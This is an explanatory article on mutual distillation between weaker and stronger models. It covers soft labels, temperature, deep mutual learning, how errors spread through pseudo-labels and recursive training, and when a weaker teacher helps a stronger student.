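# Two-way distillation between weaker and stronger models: how errors spread, and when validation gates prevent it

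## Distillation, and what changes when two models teach each other

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get nearly the accuracy of a large model from a small one that costs less to run. Rich Caruana and his collaborators transferred the knowledge of an ensemble (a group of models that pool their predictions) into a single small model. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) later gave the method its name and its usual form. In mutual distillation, also called co-distillation, two or more models train together or in turns, and each teaches the others. The models are seldom equally good, so a weaker model usually helps train a stronger one. Researchers disagree about whether this does harm, and how much.

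### What a soft label adds

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Ordinary training compares the probabilities with a hard label, which puts 1 on the correct answer and 0 on all the others. Distillation compares them with a soft label, the teacher's full probability distribution over the answers. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good model will hardly ever confuse the car with a garbage truck, yet it gives "garbage truck" a far higher probability than "carrot". The soft label includes this information, which the hard label leaves out, and it is a large part of what the teacher has learned about how things resemble one another.

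There is a practical snag. A good teacher is so confident that the probabilities of the wrong answers sit close to zero, where they have almost no influence on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit $z_i$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the usual softmax, and a higher $T$ flattens the distribution. Suppose that a teacher looks at the BMW and computes logits of 8 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". The possible training targets are then:

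| Target | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Soft label, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Suppose that, at temperature 4, one student assigns 0.70 to "car", 0.25 to "truck" and 0.05 to "carrot", while another assigns 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, treating a car as more like a carrot than a truck. At temperature 1, both assign 0.984 to "car". Their loss against the hard label is the same, 0.016, so training on that label doesn't favor either student.

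The soft label separates them. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the student's distribution $q$ equals the teacher's distribution $p$ and grows as they part. Against the teacher's soft label at temperature 4, the first student's divergence is 0.014 and the second's is 0.263, about nineteen times as large. Some papers write the loss as a cross-entropy instead. It makes no difference to the student: as Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set out, that cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution, and the second part is a constant so long as the teacher stays fixed.

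How much to soften the teacher's outputs has to be found by trial. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the goal as a distribution soft enough to show how the classes relate, but not so flat that the information becomes noise, and says that a single fixed temperature does this unevenly across examples. The best temperature also depends on the student's size. In Hinton and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with 300 or more units in each of two layers, while a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

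Where true labels exist, practitioners usually train on both kinds of target at once. *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026) writes out the standard mixture:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{CE} + (1-\alpha)\, T^2\, D_{KL}(p^T \,\|\, q^T)$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary loss on the true label, $p^T$ and $q^T$ are the teacher's and student's distributions at temperature $T$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. In that paper's main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.3, which leaves 70% of the weight on the teacher. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the weaker training signal that softening produces. The gradient on each of the student's logits is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, and at high temperatures the difference $q_i - p_i$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, so the gradient falls as $1/T^2$. Without the correction, raising $T$ above 1 would shift most of the training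 signal to the true labels. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the true labels than on the soft ones. They kept the true labels because a small student cannot match its teacher exactly, and they found it helpful for the remaining error to lean towards the right answer.

Distillation can transfer much of what a teacher model has learned. On MNIST, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on hard labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images, so the student could learn about 3s only from the probability the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. Training without 3s left the student's bias towards that class much too low, but after the researchers raised it, the student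 classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly.

The loss does not measure whether the teacher is right. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) lists as a limit of standard distillation that the student can also learn the teacher's biases.

Distillation between language models applies the same losses at every position in the text, where the student matches a distribution whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the vocabulary. In on-policy distillation, which Song and Zheng survey, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. The student therefore gets guidance on the mistakes it actually makes, which the teacher's own answers might never contain. Song and Zheng also caution that a capable teacher can give misleading guidance when it has to continue from a student's mistaken beginning.

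### Two models, two losses

In the arrangement described so far, the teacher has finished its training before the student starts, and its weights stay frozen. Mansourian and colleagues call this offline distillation and set it against online distillation, in which teacher and student train at the same time. The best-known version of the latter with two equal partners is deep mutual learning, which Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, introduced. Two networks start untrained. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for their predicted distributions and $y$ for the true label. Their losses are

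$$L_1 = L_{CE}(p_1, y) + D_{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1)$$

$$L_2 = L_{CE}(p_2, y) + D_{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$$

Each network's loss has two terms, one for the true label and one for how far its predictions diverge from the other network's. For each small batch of training examples, the procedure computes both networks' predictions, updates the first network, recomputes that network's predictions, and uses the new ones to update the second network. With more than two networks, the second term is the average of a network's divergences from all the others.

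The formulas for deep mutual learning look like ordinary distillation applied in both directions, but the targets change during training. A frozen teacher gives the same soft label for an image throughout training, whatever mistakes the student makes. In deep mutual learning, what one network learns from the other changes the soft labels it provides in return.

For a single example, with the second network held fixed, $L_1$ is lowest when $p_1$ is the average of the true label and $p_2$. Suppose the picture is again of a car. The first network gives the three classes 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the second, which is doing worse, gives them 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The first network's target is then 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so for now the second network is pulling it away from the right answer. The second network's target is 0.90, 0.075 and 0.025, which is much better than its current prediction. As the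 second network improves, the first network's target for "car" rises too, reaching 0.95 when the second network gives "car" 0.90.

Zhang and colleagues raise the worry that this might be the blind leading the blind. They answer that the true labels guide each network throughout training, which limits where the group can drift. The calculation supports this for labelled training examples, because the two networks minimise both losses together only when they both predict the true label. It also shows that without the label term, as on unlabelled data, any prediction the two networks share minimises the loss, even if it is wrong.

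According to Zhang and colleagues, the networks learn from the probabilities they each assign to the wrong classes. Both networks soon rank the correct class first on most of the training examples, but because they started from different random weights, they differ over which classes come second and third. These differences provide the same sort of information as the soft label in the BMW example.

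### Why anyone would do it

The simplest reason to use mutual distillation is that a strong teacher may not be available. A large teacher has to be trained first, and the most capable models have no better model to learn from. Mutual distillation needs only peers, and both may improve.

There are also engineering reasons to have models teach each other. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) trained copies of one architecture side by side, each with an extra loss term that pulled its predictions towards the average of the others'. They argued that the distinction between teacher and student is unnecessary. On very large datasets, the method let them use extra machines to train about twice as fast, even after adding machines in the usual way had stopped helping. It needed only one training stage and made the final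 predictions more consistent from one run to the next. They expected only minor accuracy gains over well-tuned distillation from a fixed teacher.

Anil and colleagues switched on the distillation term only after an initial period of ordinary training, since early on it "is not very useful or may even be counterproductive". This already restricts when a model can teach, but the restriction is based on training time instead of a test.

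Researchers have since applied the practice to language models. *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (2026) starts two branches from one base model, then alternates between training each branch with reinforcement learning on its own kind of problem and distilling the branches into each other. The design depends on the branches differing enough to have something to teach each other while staying similar enough to learn it.

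### Stronger, weaker, and on which data

"Stronger" and "weaker" refer here to scores on the task in question, not model size, though larger models often score higher. In *Be My Tutor*, Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) paired students built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-8B. Before the joint training, one scored 65.1 on materials science and 48.1 on physics, and the other scored 56.0 and 51.6. The first was stronger in materials science and the second in physics, so neither can be called the stronger model without naming the subject.

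A score also depends on the examples used to compute it. Researchers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They fit the model's weights on the first, the training data. A model can do well on these examples by memorising them, so researchers use a second set that plays no part in fitting the weights, the held-out or validation data, to choose settings, decide when to stop training and compare models. Many such decisions gradually adapt the model to the held-out examples too, so researchers leave the third set, the test data, untouched until the end and use it to compute the score they publish. Holding out data leaves fewer examples for training. *Performance-Aware Mutual Knowledge Distillation for Improving Neural Architecture Search* (Xie and Du, 2022) splits the 60,000 small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 25,000 for training, 25,000 held out and 10,000 for testing. In its search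 phase, half of the images outside the test set were used to judge models and designs rather than to fit weights.

Labels are often scarcer than this, and a model may then have to supply its own. In self-training, the same model is both teacher and student. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey of the method, describes the loop: train a classifier on the few labelled examples, use it to label the unlabelled ones, keep the labels whose confidence passes a threshold, train a new classifier on the enlarged set, and repeat. The added labels are pseudo-labels, which are a model's guesses treated as correct during training. *Deep Learning Approaches for Medical Imaging Under Varying Degrees of Label Availability* (2025) distinguishes this from co-training, in which several models produce pseudo-labels for one another. Self-training is the shortest loop of this kind, because a model's mistakes return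 to it without passing through a second model that might have disagreed.

### The dispute

Xie and Du think that mutual distillation is usually practised recklessly, between any pair of models "without scrutiny", and that this may lead to a vicious circle. A model that performs badly generates inaccurate knowledge. The models that train on it get worse, and so does their teaching, so the first model declines further when it learns from them. Xie and Du call the outcome collective failure. Their description of the circle leaves out the true labels, although their training loss has a term for them, as do Zhang and colleagues' losses. We can't tell from the verbal argument whether that term is strong enough to break the circle.

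Several other reports, however, found that weaker models help. Zhang and colleagues found that a large network gained from training alongside a smaller, less accurate one. In *Can Recommender Systems Teach Themselves?* (2026), training data generated by a weak model improved a strong one by 1.95%, though stronger teachers improved every student more. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) mixed a weaker model's logits into the training of a stronger language model and, on Google's small Gemma 3 model, beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 4.4 points in mathematics. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) got useful supervision from a teacher worse than the student by using its contrast with a better teacher to decide which tokens to encourage.

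The deep mutual learning result counts most against Xie and Du, because it is the only one of these results in which a stronger model trains directly to match a weaker one, the situation they warn about. In the contrastive method, the weak model is partly an example of what to avoid, and a student that learns from the contrast is not copying the weak model's answers. The recommender result concerns generated data.

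The proposed remedy is a validation gate, which lets one model teach another only if it scores better on held-out data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, such a gate would have let the large network teach the small one but not the reverse, so the large network would have lost whatever it gained from the small one.

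## How an error passes between two models and back

Xie and Du describe a vicious circle in which a badly performing model harms the models that learn from it, then gets worse by learning from them. They criticize several existing methods, including deep mutual learning, for this problem.

The last step is the doubtful one, because the other models started out better than A. Learning from A may have harmed them, but as long as they are still better than A, A should gain from copying them. For A to get worse, the others would have to become worse than A. A model that copies A perfectly ends up exactly as bad as A, so something other than imitation would have to make them worse than that.

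### Averaging harms the stronger model but does not spiral

An invented example shows how far imitation alone can go. Let a model's error be the probability that it gives to wrong answers, averaged over all the examples. The stronger model has error $e_s$, the weaker model has error $e_w$, and there are no true labels. In every round the stronger model's predictions move a fraction $a$ of the way towards the weaker model's, and the weaker model's predictions move a fraction $b$ of the way towards the stronger model's. The new errors are

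$$e_s' = (1-a)\,e_s + a\,e_w$$

$$e_w' = (1-b)\,e_w + b\,e_s$$

Multiply the equation for the stronger model by $b$ and the equation for the weaker model by $a$, and add them. The terms that contain $ab$ cancel, which leaves

$$b\,e_s' + a\,e_w' = b\,e_s + a\,e_w$$

So this weighted sum is the same after every round. The gap between the two errors, meanwhile, shrinks by a factor of $1-a-b$ each time. The errors therefore meet, and the constant sum fixes where:

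$$e_\infty = \frac{b\,e_s + a\,e_w}{a+b}$$

Suppose the errors start at 0.1 and 0.4 and both fractions are 0.3. The table compares this case with a loop in which the weaker model does not teach ($a = 0$).

| Round | Both teach: stronger | Both teach: weaker | Only the stronger teaches: stronger | Only the stronger teaches: weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.310 | 0.100 | 0.310 |
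| 2 | 0.226 | 0.274 | 0.100 | 0.247 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.260 | 0.100 | 0.203 |
| Limit | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Averaging raises the stronger model's error to two and a half times its starting value, with more than half of the increase coming in the first round. But each round adds less error than the one before, the weaker model improves throughout, and neither model ever becomes worse than the weaker one was at the start. Blocking transfer from the weaker model to the stronger one is the best policy for both models here. Slowing that transfer also helps. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, both models' errors approach 0.175.

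Hara and Yamada (2007) found the same weighted average in *Optimization of the Asymptotic Property of Mutual Learning*, which studies two linear perceptrons, networks whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. Both perceptrons first learn from a teacher, then only from each other. Each perceptron's alignment with the teacher converges to the average above, with the two learning step sizes in place of $a$ and $b$.

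Errors behave differently in Hara and Yamada's analysis than in the invented example, because they measure squared error and mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. In their worked case, the students begin with errors of 0.4 and 0.8, and by their formulas both finish at 0.3 if the step sizes are equal, which is lower than either began. Hara and Yamada say the better student nevertheless tends to get worse when the two start out unequal, and their formulas give this result for students that are more alike than those in the worked case. Mistakes can't cancel in the invented example, so it shows what averaging does without cancellation.

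### Agreement is not accuracy

Once the two models have settled at 0.25, their predictions match and the distillation loss is zero, so anyone watching only that loss would think the training had gone perfectly.

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed this problem for a fixed teacher. Their setting has three functions: the truth $t_0$, the teacher $t$ and the student $s$. The truth depends on a factor that the teacher has no means of representing, and a single number sets how strong that factor is. The imitation error $E_{ts}$ is half the average squared difference between teacher and student. The true error $E_{t_0s}$ is the same quantity for truth and student, and $E_{t_0t}$ for truth and teacher. Expanding the squares gives

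$$E_{t_0s} - E_{ts} = E_{t_0t} + \mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-t)(t-s)\big]$$

If the student copies the teacher perfectly, $t-s$ is zero everywhere, and the only error left is the teacher's. Hara and Hino proved that the strength of the missing factor does not affect the course of training or the imitation error, because the factor never enters the training signal. The true error, however, always rises with the factor's strength. In their calculations, the gap between the two errors grew from zero with no missing factor to about 0.27 with the strongest factor and the most complex truth they tried. Using a larger student hardly changed the gap.

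They contrast this with earlier models in which the teacher's faults are random and a student can end up more accurate than its teacher. A student can't improve on its teacher in this way when the fault comes from what the teacher cannot represent. Their student sees no true labels, so the setting is harsher than deep mutual learning. But it does match what happens on unlabelled data, where two models that share a blind spot can come to agree completely without their agreement revealing anything about what both miss.

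### What true labels change

Now let each model in the invented example also move a fraction $c$ of the way towards the true label, where the error is zero. The stronger model's rule becomes

$$e_s' = (1-a-c)\,e_s + a\,e_w$$

and the weaker model's rule changes in the same way. The weighted sum that used to stay constant now shrinks by a factor of $1-c$ in every round, so any positive $c$, however small, eventually brings both errors to zero on the labelled examples.

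With the labels, the stronger model's error still rises at first, but the increase is no longer permanent. With $c = 0.1$ and the other numbers as before, the error goes from 0.1 to 0.18 and then 0.189, starts to fall, and gets back below 0.1 only in the ninth round. Training on the labels alone, at the same rate, would have reduced it to 0.039 by then.

Labels can correct errors only where they exist and are right. If 5% of the labels are wrong, both models move towards the same wrong answers, and the error settles at 0.05 instead of zero. Neither model can correct the other, because both learned the mistake from the same labels. On unlabelled examples, errors are corrected only through what the models generalise from the labelled ones.

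Theory supports even a modest use of labels. In *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021) bounded the squared error of a student that trains only on its teacher's probabilities, and the bound includes the teacher's own squared error. They also constructed a case in which the student can't avoid that term. The teacher estimates class frequencies from $n$ examples but shrinks its estimates towards zero, by an amount that decreases only slowly as $n$ grows. The student inherits this bias, and its squared error falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. When Dao and colleagues added a correction to the loss, built from the difference between each true label and the teacher's probability, the squared error fell as $1/n$. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is 0.0001 with the correction and 0.01 without it.

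Which examples have labels also matters. In *TallyTrain*, Achanta and Reed (2026) trained a group of networks that each had private labelled data and exchanged predictions on a shared set of examples. They proved that the exchange brings the networks towards agreement, but note that the proof does not cover correctness. If the shared examples have true labels, training on those labels keeps the networks near the right answers. Without those labels, plain imitation drifted into collapse, even though every network kept training on its own labelled data. Achanta and Reed prevent this by gradually reducing the weight of imitation to zero.

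### What it takes to make a spiral

Under the averaging rule, neither model's error can rise above the weaker model's starting error. Errors can spiral only if some step makes the training target worse than the average of the two models, which several common practices can do.

The clearest way for an exchange between two models to make an error worse is by turning soft outputs into hard labels. For example, on an unlabelled question with two possible answers, the stronger model might give the right answer a probability of 0.55 and the weaker model 0.2. If they train on each other's soft outputs at equal rates, both will settle at the average, 0.375. But if the procedure uses the answer with the higher average as a pseudo-label for both models, it will choose the wrong answer, which averages 0.625, and the target for the right answer becomes zero. If both models move three tenths of the way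 to that target in each round, the stronger one drops from 0.55 to 0.385 and then to 0.27, while the weaker one drops from 0.2 to 0.14 and then to 0.098. Both continue towards zero, so even the stronger model, which initially favoured the right answer, eventually gives it a lower probability than the weaker model did at the start. Xie and Du's argument depends on this kind of decline.

Hard labels also require the true label to have more weight than the mistaken pseudo-label, whereas with soft outputs any weight on the true label was enough. If the true label for this question has weight $c$ and the pseudo-label has weight $a$, both models settle at a probability of $c/(a+c)$ for the right answer. With $c = 0.1$ and $a = 0.3$, that is 0.25, so the mistake survives even though the correct label is present in every round. If $c$ is larger than $a$, the probability rises above one half, and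 the pseudo-label switches to the right answer and starts to reinforce it.

Hardening can also turn a hesitant right answer into a certain one. If the weaker model had given the right answer a probability of 0.5, the average would have been 0.525, and both models would have become more certain of it. The overall effect depends on how often the more likely answer is correct, and it can be positive. When Achanta and Reed had their networks vote with hard labels on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 33.2%, compared with 31.8% for averaged soft labels and 32.0% for no exchange. They explain that networks early in training have nearly flat distributions, and that averaging these makes the target even flatter. The shared images in this test also had true labels, which carried half of the weight in the loss, so the result doesn't show that hard votes are safe without true labels.

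Keeping only confident pseudo-labels is a common precaution. A threshold of 0.7 would have excluded the wrong answer above, which had a confidence of 0.625. But a threshold keeps any mistake that both models are confident about, and each round of training on that mistake makes it more likely to pass again. The threshold also removes questions the models are unsure about from training. Majority votes have a similar weakness. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) reports that a single model trained on its own majority answers improved at first and later declined sharply, except when the researchers used the true answers to remove the wrong majorities.

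Generating text causes some hardening by default. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that the usual ways of generating text from a language model favour likely sequences over a faithful sample, so even a model that matched its data perfectly would produce too many common sequences and too few rare ones. A model trained on this text learns the skewed proportions and skews them further when it generates text of its own.

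Fresh noise at each retraining is a separate cause of error, even without a weak model. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a fair die. If it is rolled ten times, there is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. If the die is then reweighted to match those rolls, it can never show a 2 again, and repeating the process can only remove more faces.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, worked out how such noise builds up when several models train on a shared pool of generated data. Let $\alpha$ be the generated share of each new training set, with the original real data making up the rest. In the simplest case of their formula, with one quantity to estimate and equally informative datasets, the variance that the generated data add after $t$ rounds is

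$$v_t = \alpha^2\,(v_{t-1} + s)$$

where $s$ is the sampling noise of a single round. With no real data ($\alpha = 1$), the variance grows by $s$ every round and never stops. With half real data it levels off at a third of $s$. At $\alpha = 0.9$ it still levels off, but at more than four times $s$. Real data thus do for noise what true labels do for mistakes, and a small share is enough to prevent unlimited growth without keeping the error low.

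Deep mutual learning uses soft outputs and has true labels for its training images, so it lacks the two conditions that led to the wrong answer to the question above. Xie and Du's measurements are consistent with this: networks trained with deep mutual learning had error rates within one percentage point of those of networks trained alone.

### Errors that researchers have followed from model to model

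Several groups have traced particular mistakes through training to see how errors spread in practice. In *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants*, Son, Na and colleagues (2020) studied one-way chains, in which a large teacher trains a slightly smaller network, which trains a smaller one, and so on down to the student. They argued that each network passes its mistakes to the next and adds some of its own, which they called an error avalanche. In their main test on CIFAR-100, a ten-layer network taught an eight-layer one, followed by networks with six, four and two layers. They measured how much the wrong answers of neighbouring networks overlapped. The overlap was higher in the chain than in their own method, in which every network learns from all the larger ones, and the difference grew towards the student.

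The accuracies are less dramatic than the name. They used between one and seven intermediate networks:

| Training of the two-layer student | Accuracy, chain | Accuracy, all larger networks teach |
|---|---|---|
| One intermediate network | 44.57% | 45.85% |
| Three intermediate networks | 45.14% | 48.92% |
| Seven intermediate networks | 44.07% | 49.56% |

The longest chain did slightly worse than the shorter ones, which is consistent with an avalanche, but better than direct distillation from the large teacher (42.56%) and training with no teacher (about 41%). In the chain with three intermediate networks, accuracy rose from 56.2% for the teacher to 57.5% for the six-layer network, and fell only when the networks became very small. Inherited mistakes are therefore hard to separate from a lack of capacity here. The rival method's lower overlap may also reflect its networks making fewer mistakes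 to share. Son and colleagues do establish that a student gains from having more than one teacher, since when one makes a mistake, another disagrees.

A high overlap between a student's errors and its teacher's is poor evidence that distillation has done harm. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, paired each of six teachers with each of five small students to recognise the sprays of particles that top quarks leave in a detector. The loss gave 70% of the weight to the teacher and 30% to the true label. The students reproduced even mistakes that only their own teacher had made, but all 30 ranked the particle sprays more accurately than the same networks trained without a teacher.

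How often a student picks up a teacher's mistake depends partly on the direction of the KL divergence. *ErrOPD* (2026) planted a rare fault in a teacher by cutting off a few of the lists in its training data after the seventh item. The teacher then made this mistake in 2.25% of its answers. Students trained with forward KL, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ is the student's, made it in about 1.5% of theirs. Students trained with reverse KL, $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, never made it in 6,400 answers. The formulas suggest why. Forward KL averages over what the teacher would write, so it penalises a student for leaving out anything the teacher sometimes does. Reverse KL averages over what the student would write, so a student that never cuts lists short gets almost no signal to begin doing so. Deep mutual learning uses forward KL, the version that passed on the planted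 error, in both directions.

An error can also pass from student to teacher without changing the teacher's weights. In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to judge text that the student has begun. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how this affects the teacher by having it finish the student's partial solutions. As the student's part grew longer, the share of correct completions fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended in the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. The teacher seldom gave those answers when it started from scratch, so it was mostly following the student's mistake. When the researchers prompted it to list the errors in the same partial solutions, between 73% and 81% of the errors it flagged were real, even where it could rarely recover the right answer. The teacher's next-token probabilities can therefore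 deteriorate while its ability to criticise stays much the same. Training the student on those probabilities reinforces the student's own mistake. This is a short version of Xie and Du's circle, within a single exchange between student and teacher.

Wrong solutions don't always teach wrong answers, however. *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a test on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in which each training group included two peer solutions. When both peer solutions had the wrong final answer, the model's average score on three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 19.1% to 43.4%. When one was right and one was wrong, it rose to 40.8%. A solution with a wrong final answer may contain many correct steps, and a model can learn from them when training compares distributions token by token. The invented example is too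 pessimistic for long answers, because in it every model has a single error figure and everything it teaches is equally bad.

Vu and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a full loop. They took three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model, and fine-tuned one on science questions, one on primary-school mathematics and one on a different collection of science questions. For 15 generations, each model then trained on a mixture of real data and text that all three had generated. No one checked which model was better at which task. A model began with a loss of about 3 on a task it had not been fine-tuned on, compared with about 2 for the model that had. When half of the training data was generated text, its loss also fell to about 2.

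This gain came through the channel that Xie and Du distrust. The theory of Vu and colleagues predicts that error rises as the generated share approaches one, and they report that the language models behaved similarly. The mixture also made the three models more alike on every task. Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, list this loss of diversity as a risk of mutual imitation. Models that make the same mistakes can learn less from one another, so a loop can eliminate its own benefit without making any model worse.

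## When a weaker teacher improves a stronger student

Two predictors that make different mistakes can be more accurate combined than the better one is alone. Bates and Granger (1969) showed this with two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They weighted each set based on its past errors and found that the combined forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either original set. Their result is the simplest argument against excluding a weaker model.

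### The best weight on a worse predictor

Suppose that each predictor's errors average out to zero. Let $s$ be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the stronger predictor's error, $w$ that of the weaker one's, and $r$ the correlation between the two errors. If the weaker predictor gets weight $k$ and the stronger one gets $1-k$, the error variance of the combination is

$$V(k) = (1-k)^2 s^2 + k^2 w^2 + 2k(1-k)\,r s w$$

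and the weight that makes it smallest is

$$k^* = \frac{s^2 - r s w}{s^2 + w^2 - 2 r s w}$$

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it can't be negative. The best weight is therefore positive exactly when $r$ is below $s/w$, and ignoring the weaker predictor is best only when $r$ is at least $s/w$. When $r$ is above $s/w$, the best weight is negative, which moves the combined prediction away from the weaker predictor's answer. The contrastive distillation method described earlier uses its weaker teacher in roughly this way.

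Take $s = 1$ and $w = 1.5$, so that the threshold is 0.67. With negative weights ruled out, the results are:

| Error correlation | Best weight on the weaker predictor | Error variance at the best weight | Error variance at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The stronger predictor alone has an error variance of 1.00. If the two predictors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the predictors equally raises the variance to 1.04, but giving the weaker one a weight of 0.23 lowers it to 0.87. Any weight between zero and 0.47 reduces the variance below 1.00. The same pair of models can therefore support either banning or allowing weaker teachers, depending on the weight given to the weaker one. A gate that either admits a teacher at full weight or excludes it does not test the weights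 in between.

The right weight is harder to find than to derive, because $s$, $w$ and $r$ have to be estimated from limited data. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the optimal weights as performing poorly in practice. Simple combinations repeatedly beat sophisticated ones, a pattern economists call the forecast combination puzzle.

The arithmetic also ignores that a student is not an average of two models. The true label on a training example has no error, so $s = 0$ and the formula gives every teacher a weight of zero, however good it is. Yet teachers do help students that have true labels, so they must improve how the student handles new examples, which the formula doesn't describe. An average also includes the weaker model's mistakes in proportion to its weight, while a student may be unable to learn some of them.

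### Networks that train together

The early evidence on real networks comes from image classification. Zhang and colleagues trained pairs of networks by deep mutual learning on CIFAR-100 and compared each network with the same architecture trained alone. The largest network, WRN-28-10, has 36.5 million parameters, while MobileNet has 3.3 million and ResNet-32 has 0.5 million.

| Stronger network (accuracy alone) | Peer (accuracy alone) | Change in the stronger network | Change in the peer |
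|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (78.69%) | ResNet-32 (68.99%) | +0.27 | +1.74 |
| WRN-28-10 (78.69%) | MobileNet (73.65%) | +1.59 | +3.74 |
| MobileNet (73.65%) | ResNet-32 (68.99%) | +2.48 | +2.11 |

A peer that scored five points lower and was one-eleventh the size helped WRN-28-10 as much as a second WRN-28-10 did. When two copies of WRN-28-10 were paired, they gained 1.59 and 1.39 points. With ResNet-32, which scored almost ten points lower, WRN-28-10 still improved, but only slightly.

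Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), however, found in *Online Knowledge Distillation via Collaborative Learning* that training with a weaker network made a stronger one less accurate. They ran deep mutual learning on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 scored 76.8% alone and 75.8% when it trained with ResNet-18, which scored 71.2% alone and gained half a point from the joint training. They attributed ResNet-50's drop to the small network's predictions, which conflicted with both the large network's predictions and the true labels.

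The difference in accuracy between the two networks can't be the whole reason, since it was 5.6 points here and 5.0 points for WRN-28-10 and MobileNet. Guo and colleagues ran deep mutual learning on CIFAR-100 with a pair only 2.3 points apart, and both networks improved. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so a network can overfit it more easily, and a peer may help mainly by preventing that.

KDCL keeps the weak peer but changes what it can contribute. The networks all learn from one shared target instead of copying each other, and the procedure builds this target from their outputs and the true label. In one version, the target gives each wrong class the lowest score that any network gave it relative to the right class. A weak network can then only make the target more accurate, because the procedure discards its worse scores. With this target and ResNet-18 as its peer, ResNet-50's accuracy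 rose from 76.8% to 77.8%, and ResNet-18's rose to 73.1%. Even a half-width MobileNetV2, which scored 64.8% alone, raised ResNet-50 to 77.7%. KDCL also shows each network a differently distorted copy of every image, which accounts for part of the gain, though on CIFAR-100 most of the gain remained without this step.

Another version of KDCL uses the optimal-weight formula. It measures the networks' errors on held-out images, computes the best weights after each pass through the training data, and uses the weighted average as the target. This was the best version of KDCL on CIFAR-100 but the worst on ImageNet, where ResNet-50 reached 77.1%. It still beat deep mutual learning there. Guo and colleagues blame the ImageNet result on imprecise estimates of the weights, the same difficulty the forecasters had.

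A later re-test is less favourable to mutual learning in general. *Deep Mutual Learning: A Critical Analysis of Online Distillation*, from the German company inovex, tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. At a high learning rate, some networks crashed to accuracy no better than guessing and never recovered, while their peers were still being trained to match them. The best network in each group averaged 82.6% accuracy, against more than 89% for networks trained alone. A gentler training schedule stopped the crashes, but mutual learning still did no better than training alone.

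Of the results in these experiments, the crashes come closest to Xie and Du's collective failure. One network failed completely and made the others worse, but the best of them still classified four in five images correctly. The true labels limited the damage, as the averaging model in the previous section predicts, but did not prevent it.

### Help from a teacher that knows very little

In mutual learning both networks change at once, which makes it hard to tell what the weaker one contributes. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, avoided this problem by reversing ordinary distillation. They trained a small network first, froze it, and used it to teach a larger one that also learned from the true labels. In averages over three runs on CIFAR-100, a MobileNetV2 with 68.38% accuracy raised ResNet18 from 75.87% to 77.28% and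 the much larger ResNeXt29 from 81.03% to 81.53%. Guo and colleagues saw the same effect when a network at 69.9% taught one at 72.2%, which rose to 74.5%.

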